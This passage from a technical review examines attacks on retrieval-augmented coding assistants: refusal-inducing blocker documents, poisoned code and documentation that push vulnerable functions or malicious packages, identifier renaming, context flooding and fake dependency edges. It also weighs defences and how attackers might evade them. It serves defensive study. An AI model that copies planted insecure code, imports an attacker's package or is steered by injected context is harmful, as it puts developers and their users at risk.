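Research on ordinary text shows that distraction can stop a system from answering at all. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) added a single "blocker" document to a large collection of Wikipedia or web pages. The system retrieved five documents for each factual question and passed them to a language model. Depending on the model and setup, the blocker stopped answers to between 28% and 73% of the questions the system had answered without it.

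Each blocker had two parts. One repeated the question, which got the blocker into the top five documents more than 97% of the time. The other was a string of words that the researchers found by automated trial and error, keeping changes that moved the system's response closer to a refusal. The string didn't need to contain an instruction. The blocker took only one of the five places, and further tests showed that its content, not the loss of the document it replaced, caused the refusals.

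The attack transferred poorly between models. A blocker made for one of the six main models stopped at most 19% of answers from another. The researchers also made blockers directly for three commercial models, using ten questions for each. These blockers stopped three answers from GPT-4o mini, three from Gemini 1.5 Flash and one from GPT-4o. All of these models are now old, and ten questions are too few to rank them.

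The part of the attack that gets the blocker retrieved should also work against coding agents, since an attacker can copy a public bug report's wording into a comment or document that the agent indexes.

It is less clear that the refusal would carry over to coding agents. The system in these experiments had instructions to reply "I don't know" when it couldn't answer, and it had only one attempt. A coding agent that gets stuck can run another search or open a file directly, and a failed test gives it a reason to continue.

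Trial and error would also be expensive. The researchers needed an average of 160 rounds per blocker, with 32 candidates in each round, or roughly 5,000 queries. One of Wang and colleagues' agents cost $0.59 per run on bugs it failed to solve. At that price, 5,000 runs would cost about $3,000. An attacker could practise on a cheaper model, but that is unreliable because blockers transfer poorly between models.

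Flooding can also produce the same result. Shafran and colleagues describe an earlier attack, BadRAG, that fills the search results with documents claiming that all the context is private. When they tried it with only one document, it failed completely. So a false claim that has no effect in one document may work when most of the results repeat it.

### What the extra reading costs

An agent normally sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so a retrieved chunk adds to the bill many times. Yang and colleagues express the cost of a run as U + *c*C + *p*O. U is the number of new input tokens, C the number of input tokens the provider has already processed and cached, and O the number of output tokens. *c* and *p* are the prices of cached input and output tokens relative to new input tokens. Providers often charge a tenth of the full price or less for cached input, which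 makes *c* about 0.1.

If an agent retrieves B tokens and keeps them in context for R further requests, they cost as much as B(1 + *c*R) new tokens, where *c* is the price of a cached token as a fraction of the price of a new one. Seven planted chunks of 500 tokens each add 3,500 tokens. Over 40 further requests with *c* = 0.1, they cost as much as 17,500 new tokens, or 143,500 without the cache discount.

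Even useful code can cost more than it saves. In the main experiments of Yang and colleagues, about 14,000 tokens of retrieved code cut searching by 18% to 34% but raised the cost of a run by 33% to 42%, with no measurable increase in fixed bugs. Those agents replaced the code with a short index partway through. Keeping the code to the end raised costs by 80% to 127%. Planted code would add the same tokens without reducing searches.

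Removing a distractor also costs money, because changing an earlier part of the conversation invalidates the cache for everything after it. If S tokens follow the removed chunk, the agent pays full price for them once more. Removal saves money only if R*c*B > (1 − *c*)S, where R is the number of further requests, *c* is the price of a cached token as a fraction of the full price, and B is the chunk's length in tokens. For a 1,000-token chunk followed by 5,000 tokens, with *c* = 0.1, the agent must make more than 45 further requests before removal saves money. If an agent recognises a planted chunk late in a run, it may therefore be cheaper to leave the chunk in place, even though it can keep distracting the model.

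The delay is harder to measure in minutes, since these experiments count tokens and steps. But many agents also have a fixed limit. The simpler of the two main agents in *Context Has a Price* stops after 50 steps or 64,000 tokens of context. LocAgent's code-fetching tool returns an average of 7,100 tokens per result, and three useless results of that size would fill a third of that context. A large enough flood could make such an agent reach its limit before it finds the bug, even if the model recognises every planted chunk as irrelevant.

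## What happens when the planted code is harmful rather than irrelevant?

There is little direct evidence on context stuffing, but researchers have studied a similar attack, knowledge-base poisoning, in more detail. The attacker plants harmful code or documentation in the collection that a retriever searches, hoping that the model will copy it. A poisoned snippet must appear in the search results, just as an irrelevant lookalike must, so these studies show how easily planted code is retrieved and what the model then does with it.

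An attack with harmful code succeeds only if the planted code reaches the model and the model then produces the harmful result. If the first happens in a share *r* of attempts and the second in a share *g* of those, the attack success rate is *r* × *g*. For example, *r* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.6 give a success rate of 30%. Context stuffing can do damage with a high *r* alone, because planted code that reaches the model may displace something useful.

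### Does the planted code reach the model?

Lin and colleagues took 12,053 functions in C, C++, Java and Python, each in a vulnerable and a repaired version, and built the knowledge base from the repaired versions. An attacker who knew the developer's query then added the vulnerable function that best matched it. The system gave the model only the top search result, so the planted function had to rank first to reach the model. A vulnerable function ranked first for 38% of queries with an embedding retriever, but for only 5% with BM25, the word-counting method.

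BM25 isn't necessarily safer. The attacker chose functions with a separate embedding model, which suited the embedding retriever better than BM25. The embedding retriever also ranked the right function first for 79% of queries, compared with 14% for BM25, and a retriever that is good at finding relevant code is also good at finding relevant planted code.

An attacker who didn't know the queries did much worse. To simulate this, Lin and colleagues grouped similar functions and planted vulnerable counterparts of the most typical ones. Adding about 2,400, equal to 20% of the knowledge base, made a vulnerable function the top result for 9% of queries. Adding 9,642 raised this to 35%, still below what one well-chosen function per query achieved. The gap shows how much an attacker can gain from a public bug report.

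In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) let the attacker write the vulnerable code instead of choosing from existing examples. They took repaired functions, broke the safeguard in each and added a comment falsely claiming that the code was safe. They planted 85 such functions (65 in Java and 20 in C) among 12,053 benign entries, making up 0.7% of the total. The functions covered ten types of weakness, including SQL injection, where user input can change a database command.

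All 85 planted functions appeared in the top three results for their matching queries. They stayed there when the researchers reworded the queries, although the average similarity score fell from 0.77 to 0.72. The design partly explains this result, since each query described the task that the planted function performed. On 50 tasks that the attacker hadn't anticipated, planted functions reached the top three only eight times.

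In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) planted documentation instead of code. Their attacker wanted models to recommend a particular package, which the attacker could then publish with malicious code inside. They added text to programming guides to raise the guides' retrieval ranking, and added comments that recommended the package. The attacker had examples of typical questions but not the ones victims would ask.

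For a fake version of Matplotlib, a plotting library, planted documents made up only 0.15% of the collection but took an average of 7.4 of the top ten results, crowding out most other documents. However, the attack depended heavily on guessing which retriever the victim used. For a fake version of the data library pandas, the average fell from 6.9 to between 1.7 and 3.3 when the guess was wrong.

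### What does the model do with it?

The table shows how often two of Lin and colleagues' four models wrote vulnerable code when they used the embedding retriever.

| Knowledge base | Vulnerable function ranked first | CodeLlama wrote vulnerable code | GPT-4o wrote vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 29% | 26% |
| Known query, one function added | 38% | 48% | 42% |
| Unknown queries, 20% added | 9% | 36% | 32% |
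| Unknown queries, 80% added | 35% | 47% | 41% |

The 48% in the paper's abstract thus includes the 29% that CodeLlama produced without an attack. The attacker also chose a separate function for each query, so the 48% doesn't measure the effect of a single planted function.

A language model judged which code was vulnerable, and a manual check found it correct 72% to 84% of the time, depending on the programming language. The absolute vulnerability rates are therefore uncertain. If the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on clean and poisoned runs, those mistakes shrink the measured difference, so the true effect on CodeLlama could exceed 19 points.

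Close matches did the most harm. The four models wrote vulnerable code 28% of the time on average when the retrieved example had a similarity score below 20% to a known query, and 53% of the time when the score was above 80%. Part of this rise is due to retrieval, since the closest matches were also the most likely to be planted.

The generation results were higher in CodePoisonRAG, where every planted function reached the model. Code Llama reproduced the chosen weakness in 79 of 85 cases, and Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did so in 68 each. When Gadey and colleagues added benign counterparts instead of the poisoned functions, Code Llama still produced the weakness in 25 cases, so 54 of the 85, or about 64 percentage points, are attributable to the attack.

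Without the false safety comments, Code Llama still reproduced the weakness in 77 cases, down from 79, so a defence that removed every comment would have prevented almost none of them. The type of weakness mattered more. All three models reproduced unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data, in only five of ten cases, and Code Llama did so in three of ten even with benign code.

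The benign comparison may be less closely matched than it sounds. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen's answers had an average similarity of 0.59 to the planted functions and only 0.17 to the originals, which suggests copying. But in the paper's examples, the planted and original versions differ by about one line, so an answer similar to one should be similar to the other. The researchers probably rewrote many functions more heavily than that. The choice of judge also matters, since a second language model found the weakness in all 85 of Qwen's answers.

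ImportSnare uses a simpler test and counts an attack as successful if the attacker's package appears in an import statement. GPT-4o-mini imported the fake Matplotlib package in 67.7% of answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25.8%, GPT-4o in 9.7% and GPT-4-Turbo in 3.2%. Since the planted documents ranked equally well for each model, *g* must account for the difference. GPT-4o-mini even imported a package with "malware" in its name in 53.3% of answers, although this test seems to have had only 15 questions, judging by the percentages.

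Better ranking alone sometimes made the attack more effective. Ye and colleagues first gave GPT-4o-mini a plain recommendation for the fake Matplotlib package, with no text to raise its ranking. About three of the top ten results were planted, and the attack succeeded 19.4% of the time. Adding an older ranking technique to the same recommendation raised these figures to 4.7 documents and 38.7%. For a fake version of SciPy, a scientific library, the technique raised the number of planted documents from 2.5 to 3.7, but success fell from 29.4% to 17.6%. A small sample could explain that drop, but a higher *r* doesn't guarantee a more successful attack.

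### Changing names instead of adding code

An attacker can also change the context without adding anything to it. In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2026) renamed identifiers such as variables and functions in code that an assistant would read anyway. The renamed code behaves exactly as before, so it passes its tests and looks harmless to a reviewer.

The researchers first demonstrated this on GitHub Copilot in a small Django project. Shortening the name of one setting led Copilot to insert a user's search text directly into a database command, which made the program vulnerable to SQL injection. With the original name, Copilot wrote a safe query. They reported the problem to GitHub, which has since fixed it.

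XOXO changes the names inside the code the assistant reads but not which pieces of code it reads, so it doesn't flood the context, and precision and recall stay the same. A relevance filter would have no basis for removing the renamed code, which is still relevant.

The main experiments put three randomly chosen solved problems directly in each prompt, so they didn't test retrieval. Each prompt also included an instruction to follow the style and naming conventions of those examples. An automated search then tried different names. Where the model's interface revealed its confidence, the search combined the changes that lowered it. The attack succeeded an average of 73.2% of the time across eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

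That average combines results for two goals. The attack made correct code fail at least one test in 83.7% of cases, and made working code insecure in 52.3%. Two of the three test sets measured bugs, so the average is weighted towards the easier goal. The percentages for insecure code suggest that its test set had only 25 tasks, and that each model solved 9 to 13 of them before the attack.

These rates describe the best result of many attempts. With GPT-4.1, the search took an average of 150 queries per task on one bug test and 4,144 on the security test. The 73.2% therefore measures how often the search found at least one harmful renaming for a given prompt, and any single renaming is much less likely to cause harm. The attacker also has to reproduce the victim's context well enough to run the search, and Štorek and colleagues acknowledge that a renaming may not work in a different context.

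The resulting flaws can be hard to spot. In the three security cases the researchers examined in detail, the model left out a check instead of writing anything obviously dangerous. For 49% of the problems in HumanEval+, one of the benchmarks used to measure bugs, at least one model wrote faulty code that still passed more than 90% of the tests.

### How large is the effect in real projects?

Most of these experiments used small or old models and short, self-contained tasks. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including the more recent GPT-5.4, on 145 tasks from 51 open-source projects. For each task, they removed the code that had contained a known vulnerability and asked the model to rewrite it. They ran functional tests on the result and then attacked it with a working exploit, so they didn't rely on another model to judge the result.

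The share of code that worked but was exploitable rose by 6.3 percentage points when one insecure example was inserted, even when the context also contained the correct safeguard. This is about a tenth of the effect in CodePoisonRAG. Stronger models may explain part of the gap, but the tasks also differed. Here the models could see the rest of the file they were editing, and nobody had written the insecure example to match the exact request.

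The share of secure solutions also fell, by up to 8.1 percentage points, when Yu and colleagues withheld the code that enforced a project's security rule. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to write code that reads the dimensions of a GIF image. The request didn't mention that a dimension might be zero, which would crash the program. The model's code passed all tests but failed against the exploit every time when given any of four kinds of retrieved context that lacked a check for zero. It was secure every time with a fifth kind, which included such a check from the project's reader for another image format.

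Context stuffing can cause vulnerabilities as well as failed repairs, even when the planted code is harmless. If an attacker plants enough lookalike functions to push a safeguard out of the search results, the model may write insecure code without ever seeing an insecure example, and the planted functions would pass a security scan.

But agents often miss the safeguard even without an attacker. In 1,305 recorded runs, they saw it only 27% to 36% of the time, depending on the agent. Of the 145 tasks, 74 came from projects that already contained insecure code resembling the missing part. Ordinary retrieval methods, which aim to help the model write working code, did little for security. They raised the share of working solutions by up to 8.2 percentage points but the share of secure ones by no more than 3.7.

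### Why the percentages don't compare

Each study counts something different as a success.

| Study | What the main figure counts | Role of retrieval | Rate without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | A language model judges the code vulnerable | All answers count, whether or not the search returned planted code | 18% to 29% with the embedding retriever |
| Gadey and colleagues | A language model finds the weakness that the attacker chose | Planted code must reach the top three | 29% for Code Llama (25 of 85) |
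| Ye and colleagues | The attacker's package appears in an import statement | Measured separately | Presumably near zero for an invented package |
| Štorek and colleagues | Correct code fails a test, or working code becomes insecure | None, since the researchers supply the context | Zero by design, since only tasks the model had solved count |
| Yu and colleagues | Code passes its tests but a real exploit works | None, since the researchers insert the example | Already subtracted from the 6.3 points |

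For four types of weakness, Gadey and colleagues compare their average success rate of 97% on Code Llama with 67% from Lin and colleagues, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. The 67% is a vulnerability rate that combines results from two retrievers and covers only queries for which the search returned vulnerable code. Gadey and colleagues' attack, CodePoisonRAG, may well be the stronger one, but these figures can't show by how much.

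### Adding advice instead of removing code

*Give LLMs a Security Course* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a defence called CodeGuarder that leaves planted code in place and adds security advice next to it. The advice comes from a second collection, built from past vulnerabilities. Each entry describes what the vulnerable code was meant to do, why it was unsafe and how developers fixed it.

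CodeGuarder uses a language model to split each query into smaller tasks, then searches for advice on each one. For example, a request to copy a string involves allocating memory, so CodeGuarder retrieves advice to check the length first. It then ranks the retrieved entries by how prone language models are to each type of vulnerability, drops the less relevant ones and adds the rest to the prompt.

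According to its developers, CodeGuarder increased the share of secure code by an average of 20.12% with a clean knowledge base, and by 31.53% and 21.91% in two poisoning scenarios. It is unclear from the abstract whether these are percentage points or relative gains. If half of the code was secure before, a 30% relative gain would bring it to 65%, while a gain of 30 points would bring it to 80%. The developers also report that the code worked as well as before, and that the defence still helped with programming languages missing from its collection.

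Gadey and colleagues tested CodeGuarder against their own attack.

| Model | Successful attacks without CodeGuarder | Successful attacks with CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B | 79 of 85 | 60 of 85 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 of 85 | 51 of 85 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 of 85 | 34 of 85 |

The advice halved the attack's success on Qwen but helped much less with the other two models. Even with CodeGuarder, Code Llama produced the weakness more than twice as often as it did with benign code and no defence. The defence's effect also varied by type of weakness. Successful attacks on Code Llama fell from five of five to two of five for command injection, but only from ten of ten to nine of ten for cross-site scripting, where a web page runs an attacker's script.

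With Code Llama, 84 of the 85 planted functions still reached the top three. CodeGuarder therefore reduces *g* but hardly affects *r*. It also raised the average number of tokens from 1,238 to 2,236 and the response time from 5.2 to 9.2 seconds.

General advice can also miss rules specific to a project. In 37 of Yu and colleagues' 145 tasks, the secure solution depended on such a rule, for example which users may change a patient's record. A collection of vulnerabilities from other projects is unlikely to contain that rule, and it would not list a malicious package that an attacker published yesterday.

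CodeGuarder is even less suited to context stuffing, because irrelevant code contains no vulnerability to warn about. Security advice also won't restore a function that the model needs if the planted code has displaced it.

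## How well does relevance filtering work?

Relevance filtering removes retrieved chunks that seem unhelpful before the model reads them. Kodezi lists it as the mitigation for context stuffing. Security advice in the prompt, such as CodeGuarder's, does nothing about planted code that is merely irrelevant.

Relevance filtering predates coding agents. *Code Search* (2022), a survey of tools that help programmers find code, reports that the most popular ways to prune search results were dropping those below a similarity threshold and merging similar ones. Newer filters rerank the candidates with a second model, determine whether to search at all, or estimate whether a retrieved chunk will improve the model's prediction. Their developers mostly designed them to remove ordinary clutter, rather than text that an attacker has adapted to get past a filter.

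### What does a 70% detection rate achieve?

In the earlier example, 20 planted chunks took seven of the top ten places, which left three useful chunks and a precision of 30%. Suppose a filter removes 14 of the 20, a detection rate of 70%. The other six still rank directly behind the three useful chunks, so all six enter the top ten and only one place opens up. If the next chunk is useful, precision rises from 30% to 40% and recall from 37.5% to 50%, but otherwise both stay the same.

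A 70% detection rate per chunk gives the filter much less than a 70% chance of stopping a twenty-chunk attack. If the filter had an independent 70% chance of catching each chunk, it would catch all twenty with a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about once in 1,250 attempts. To have a 70% chance of catching all twenty, it would need to detect about 98% of planted chunks.

The attacker also has more chunks than the seven needed to fill the seven places. If a filter catches a share *d* of planted chunks, filling those places takes an average of 7/(1 − *d*) chunks, which is about 23 at a 70% detection rate, 70 at 90% and 700 at 99%. In practice, near-copies of one function will tend to pass or fail together, so a filter may remove all of them if it recognises the pattern and none if it doesn't.

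These figures assume that the filter works on the full list of candidates, so that lower-ranked chunks can move up. A filter applied only to the top ten can't replace the chunks it removes. Even if it removed all seven planted chunks, the model would get only three of the eight useful ones, so precision would be 100% but recall would stay at 37.5%. Such a filter prevents distraction but not displacement, and displacement is probably the greater threat to strong models.

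### Similarity thresholds

A similarity threshold drops every chunk that scores below a set value. It should catch crude filler, such as random functions added in bulk, but that filler would rarely reach the top ten results anyway. It can't catch code that an attacker wrote to resemble the query, because the resemblance raises the score that the threshold checks.

A threshold is more useful when the repository contains few good matches, since a top-10 search returns ten chunks however poor they are. In Gadey and colleagues' study, the search returned planted functions for eight tasks that the attacker hadn't anticipated, and six of those attacks succeeded. These functions probably matched the queries less closely than those in the main experiment, so a threshold might have kept some out, but the study didn't test one.

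The right similarity threshold is hard to choose. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Knowledge Density via Hierarchical Context Pruning for Retrieval-Augmented Repository-Level Code Completion* that strict filters often leave no candidates in repositories with little similar code. Their system, SaraCoder, therefore retrieves a larger pool than it needs and keeps the most similar quarter, whatever the scores.

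This prevents empty results, but it lets an attacker influence the threshold by adding to the pool. The top quarter of a 40-candidate pool is ten chunks. If SaraCoder's embedding model ranked the candidates in the same order as the original search, it would keep the same three useful and seven planted chunks as before. Each additional lookalike makes it harder for useful code to stay in the top quarter.

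### Removing near-duplicates

If an attacker floods retrieval with copies, a filter could keep one and drop the rest. How many it catches depends on how it defines a copy.

SaraCoder computes a fingerprint of each chunk's text and drops any chunk whose fingerprint matches an earlier one. This takes a fraction of a millisecond, but a copy with a single changed character has a different fingerprint and is kept. *Better Call Grep* (2026), a study of keyword search for code completion, uses line numbers to merge chunks that overlap or sit next to each other. This would stop one long planted function from taking several places in the results, but it wouldn't remove similar functions in different files.

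*Deduplicating and Ranking Solution Programs for Suggesting Reference Solutions* (2023) standardised solutions to programming exercises before comparing them, removing comments and other superficial differences. This caught more near-duplicates than comparing the exact text, but it missed programs that took the same approach with slight differences. It was also less effective on complex problems, which have more varied solutions. An attacker could exploit both weaknesses by making small changes to the logic of each copy.

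SaraCoder's final step, called maximal marginal relevance, doesn't need to decide what counts as a copy. It selects chunks one at a time and penalises each candidate for resembling a chunk it has already selected:

score = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × highest similarity to a selected chunk

Here λ sets the balance between relevance and variety. Suppose λ is 0.7 and SaraCoder has already selected one planted chunk. A second planted chunk has a relevance of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95 to the first, so it scores 0.63 − 0.285 = 0.345. A useful chunk with a relevance of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.3 scores 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.40, so SaraCoder selects it. But if the attacker varies the planted chunks enough to reduce their similarity to 0.7, the second one scores 0.63 − 0.21 = 0.42, and SaraCoder selects it instead of the useful chunk.

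Removing near-duplicates can even help an attacker. If a filter keeps only the higher-ranked of two similar functions, a single planted copy that outranks the original could cause the filter to discard the code the agent needs. The example functions in Gadey and colleagues' paper differ from the safe originals by about one line, so a filter might well treat each pair as duplicates.

### Reranking with a second model

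An embedding search encodes the query and each chunk separately, then compares them. A reranker reads the query and one chunk together and scores the pair. This is slower, so the system reranks only a shortlist. A good reranker should demote a chunk that shares words with the bug report but concerns something else, such as a Django migration that repeatedly mentions "models". It probably won't demote a planted function that performs the requested task unsafely, because that function is relevant to the query.

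Gadey and colleagues' experiments are among the few to test a reranker against planted code. All the planted functions still ranked in the top three, although the attacker had no access to the reranker. Rewording the queries only reduced the number of successful attacks on Code Llama from 79 to 78.

However, the researchers didn't repeat the test without the reranker, so their results don't show whether it lowered the rank of any planted function. Rerankers are also poorly suited to stopping this attack, because each planted function closely matched its query. A reranker might do much better against a flood of irrelevant lookalikes.

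*Better Call Grep* reranks its keyword matches without a second model, using BM25, which favours rare identifiers. This should rank generic code lower, but an attacker who knows or guesses the rare identifier can include it.

### Choosing not to retrieve

In *Repoformer*, Wu, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) questioned whether a code completion tool should always search the repository. They tested four models on completing calls to a project's functions. Retrieval improved the result in at most about 20% of cases and made it worse in roughly another 20%.

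Retrieval did less harm in evaluations that ran tests on the code. With the 16-billion-parameter version of StarCoder, it turned 53 of 455 function completions from failures into passes and only 16 (3.5%) from passes into failures.

Earlier systems ran a trial search and kept only good matches, or wrote a trial answer and searched if the model seemed unsure. Repoformer instead reads the current file, estimates the chance that retrieval would help, and searches only if the estimate is above a threshold. Wu and colleagues trained it on 360,000 examples, which they created by comparing a model's output with and without retrieved code.

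When Repoformer doesn't search, chunks planted in other files can't reach the model, however well written. They also can't influence whether it searches, because Repoformer decides that before retrieving them. But the method gives no protection when Repoformer does search, and an attacker would choose tasks that depend on other files, where a search is most likely.

The smallest Repoformer model searched in 61% of function-call completions at its most accurate setting. A stricter setting reduced this to 18% and made completion 69% faster than always searching, but slightly less accurate. In about 80% of the cases where the model skipped the search, its answer was already correct or retrieval wouldn't have improved it. A repair agent can't skip the search as freely, because it first has to find the file that contains the bug.

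Skipping searches saved time but barely affected accuracy. On one test of longer completions, the smallest model scored 69.97 out of 100 for similarity to the correct code when it chose whether to search, and 69.95 when it always searched. Its base model scored 63.73 with retrieval, so the improvement came from training, which included retrieved code that might not help. At least for small models, training with distractors may help more than filtering them out.

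### Testing whether a chunk helps

The most direct filter tests whether a chunk makes the model more likely to write the correct code. *Impact-driven Context Filtering For Cross-file Code Completion* measures this using the log-likelihood of the correct code, which is closer to zero when the model assigns that code a higher probability. If L₀ is the log-likelihood without the chunk and L₁ is the log-likelihood with it, the chunk's score is (L₁ − L₀)/|L₀|. The paper's formula divides by L₀ itself, but L₀ is negative, so helpful chunks would get negative scores. The researchers presumably meant its absolute value.

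For example, if a chunk raises the log-likelihood from −10 to −8, it scores 20%. The researchers call a chunk positive if it scores above 10%, negative if it scores below −5%, and neutral otherwise. They scored the top ten chunks for each of 1,600 function-call completions. Only 15% of the chunks were positive and 5.6% negative, so nearly 80% made little difference.

Removing the negative chunks raised the share of completions that exactly matched the original code from 47.3% to 50.0%, while removing the neutral ones left it almost unchanged, at 47.0%. This fits the earlier evidence that ordinary irrelevant code in the context does little harm.

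This score can't serve as a filter by itself because calculating it requires the correct answer. The researchers therefore used more than 400,000 labelled chunks from Python projects to train models to predict a chunk's label from the chunk and the unfinished code. The resulting system, CodeFilter, keeps only the chunks it predicts will be positive, and can stop once it predicts that the context is sufficient.

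The table shows the share of exact matches when the model could see the code before and after the gap. In the third column, a separate 3-billion-parameter model did the filtering. In the fourth, the researchers trained the model itself to filter and complete code.

| Model | All ten chunks | Filtered by a separate model | Trained to filter for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 47.6% | 49.2% | 51.5% |
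| CodeLlama-13B | 48.7% | 49.5% | 51.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.2% | 36.3% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.9% | 55.0% | Not tested |

Filtering by the separate model accounts for at most half of the gain in either CodeLlama model, and training probably explains much of the rest. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the four models, barely benefited. More recent models may also gain little from removing ordinary noise.

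The gains were larger where the search had returned at least one negative chunk. In these cases, CodeLlama-7B completed 9.8% of function calls exactly with all ten chunks, 10.2% without retrieval and 20.5% with CodeFilter. This is the closest the paper comes to testing an attack, but the harmful chunks were ordinary code, and the researchers had selected cases where retrieval caused problems.

CodeFilter should be the best of these filters at removing similar-looking code that doesn't help with the task. It should struggle with planted code that offers a plausible wrong answer, because it can't check its prediction against the right answer. A poisoned function might even qualify for a positive label if it differs from the safe version by only one line, since it could make most of the correct code easier to predict.

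CodeFilter also examines only the ten chunks that the search returns. Even a perfect version would leave recall at 37.5% in the running example.

### What if the attacker knows the filter?

The published gains for Repoformer, CodeFilter and SaraCoder come from tests on ordinary repositories, where nobody was trying to get past the filter. There seems to be no published test of a relevance filter for code against an attacker who knows how the filter works.

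Knowing which model scores the documents would probably help an attacker, since Ye and colleagues' planted documents took less than half as many of the top ten places when the attacker guessed the wrong retriever. A reranker or learned filter is also a scoring model, so an attacker with a copy could test planted code against it and keep the versions that pass.

The best-measured detector checks for signs of malice rather than irrelevance. In *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators*, Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan (2026) combined checks on the prompt with checks on the finished code, and the system caught 89.1% of attacks in a held-out test. Individual checks did much worse. Flagging text to which a language model assigned low probability caught 41.7%, and comparing the context with security requirements caught 54.1%.

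This test doesn't show how the system would handle attackers who knew about the system, and Del Orbe and colleagues warn that such attackers may find ways around it. Some of the system's checks look for suspicious phrases, such as appeals to backward compatibility, and others look for vulnerable code, but irrelevant lookalikes may contain neither.

The reported false alarm rate of 0.3% is also uncertain. There were only 560 test cases in total, so it can represent only one false alarm, and the true rate could easily be above 1%.

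### What does filtering cost?

A filter that is too strict can cause the harm an attacker intends, because it removes code that the model needs. When CodeFilter's settings prevented it from retrieving anything, the smallest model's exact matches fell from 50.6% to 41.2%. That 9.4-point loss is nearly three times the 3.3 points the model had gained from filtering, compared with reading all ten chunks.

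CodeFilter's effect on speed depends on how many search processes run in parallel. It increased the time spent generating code by 23% to 51%, but reduced search time by 22% to 41% because it skipped some searches. With a single search process, CodeFilter cut the average time for a function-call completion from 3.4 seconds to 1.8. With eight processes, it saved only 0.2 seconds. Del Orbe and colleagues' detector took an average of 520 milliseconds, most of it spent checking the finished code.

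Filtering can also save money. CodeFilter shortened the retrieved code by about 80%, and an agent that keeps rereading its context would save those tokens at every step. An attacker can reduce that saving by planting more code, because a reranker has to process every planted chunk on its shortlist, including those it rejects.

### Is provenance a better criterion than relevance?

An attacker can write text that scores well on any relevance measure, but they have less control over provenance, the record of who wrote and reviewed a chunk. A retriever could use that record to exclude a chunk, lower its rank or limit how many chunks one source contributes.

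Relevance filtering should work best on material that nobody has reviewed, such as comments on a public bug report or code in a proposed change, which is also where an outsider can most easily plant something. It would miss anything from a compromised maintainer account and any lookalike code that a maintainer had approved. Harmless-looking helper functions may well pass review.

Imported code is harder to judge. In Gadey and colleagues' scenario, an attacker publishes poisoned functions in a public repository or dataset, and the victim later adds them to the collection that their coding tool searches. If the index records only who imported the dataset, all 85 poisoned functions appear to come from a trusted colleague. To prevent this, the index would have to keep each function's original author and review record. Del Orbe and colleagues recommend the simpler precaution of examining third-party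 documentation as carefully as third-party code.

Provenance is little help in identifying ordinary clutter. Trusted developers wrote or generated most of the near-identical migrations in a typical Django project, and probably also the insecure lookalikes that Yu and colleagues found in real projects. A filter that trusted every established contributor would let all of this through.

Excluding newcomers' code would also remove useful work, especially in open-source projects. Limiting the number of places each source can take would remove less of it. Suppose all twenty planted chunks came from one new contributor, and the retriever gave any new contributor at most two of the top ten places. Code that was in the top ten before the attack would regain five places. The model would receive between four and six useful chunks, compared with three or four after the filter that catches 70% of planted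 chunks.

The attacker could use several accounts, but would then have to get code accepted from each of them. There seems to be no published test of such a limit for coding agents, so it is unknown how much useful code it would exclude. The limit would also need a reliable record of authorship. The author's name in a Git commit is not enough, because whoever creates the commit can enter any name. A code-hosting platform's record of who submitted and approved a change is harder to fake.

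## What does a fake dependency do, and can the graph be checked?

A fake dependency leads a graph search to code it would not otherwise have considered. If that code is genuine and its author trustworthy, a provenance check would pass it. Kodezi calls the attack "dependency confusion" and reports a 27.8% success rate, with the same gaps in method as its other figures.

### Two meanings of "dependency confusion"

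In its older meaning, the phrase refers to an attack that passes off a public package as a private one with the same name. This meaning dates from February 2021, when the security researcher Alex Birsan published *Dependency Confusion*, his account of getting into the networks of Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies. According to Willison (2021), a developer and blogger, the flaw affected the npm, pip and gem package systems, and Birsan earned more than $130,000 in rewards for reporting it.

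According to *DONAPI* (2024), which presents a detector of malicious JavaScript packages, the attacker gives the public copy of a package a higher version number than the private original, so an ordinary update selects it. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) traces the weakness to the fact that a computer, once it has installed a package, has no cryptographic proof of which registry supplied it.

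Birsan's attack and Kodezi's need separate defences. Forcing every installation through the private registry doesn't remove a false link from the code graph, and a perfect code graph doesn't stop an installer from picking the wrong package. But the attacks can combine, because a false entry in the graph may lead an agent to recommend an attacker's package, much as ImportSnare's planted documentation did.

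### How Chronos follows the graph

Kodezi published Chronos's graph search as a short algorithm.

1. **Starting nodes.** The search picks nodes that match the bug report. It also estimates how complex the report is and sets *k*, the number of hops to look ahead. One hop is one edge.
2. **Expansion.** It gathers every unvisited node within *k* hops of a starting node.
3. **Selection.** It scores these candidates for relevance and keeps the best λ*k*, where λ is a constant.
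4. **Context.** From the selected nodes, it adds those that are implementations or dependencies to the context.
5. **Stopping.** If its confidence has reached a threshold, it stops. Otherwise it takes new starting nodes from the context and repeats. If the last round barely raised its confidence, it also looks one hop further.

Edge weights determine which paths the search explores first, and the paper gives two conflicting sets. In one, implementation edges weigh 1.0, dependency edges 0.8 and documentation edges 0.6. The other covers eight edge types, including stack traces (0.97), imports (0.9), function calls (0.85) and review comments (0.6). The stopping threshold is 90% confidence in one passage and 89% in another.

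With either set of weights, a fake dependency imitates a type of edge that the search favours. If the search multiplies the weights along a path, a node two dependency edges away would have a weight of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in the smaller set, and a node two imports away would have 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in the larger one. Both would rank above a genuine document or review comment one hop away, which would have 0.6.

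### One false edge, 200 candidates

Suppose a bug report leads the search to one file, and an attacker adds a false edge from that file to a utility module with 200 other neighbours. The module is now one hop from the starting file, and its neighbours are two hops away. The false edge adds more candidates than Chronos retrieves on average, which Kodezi reports as 127 nodes.

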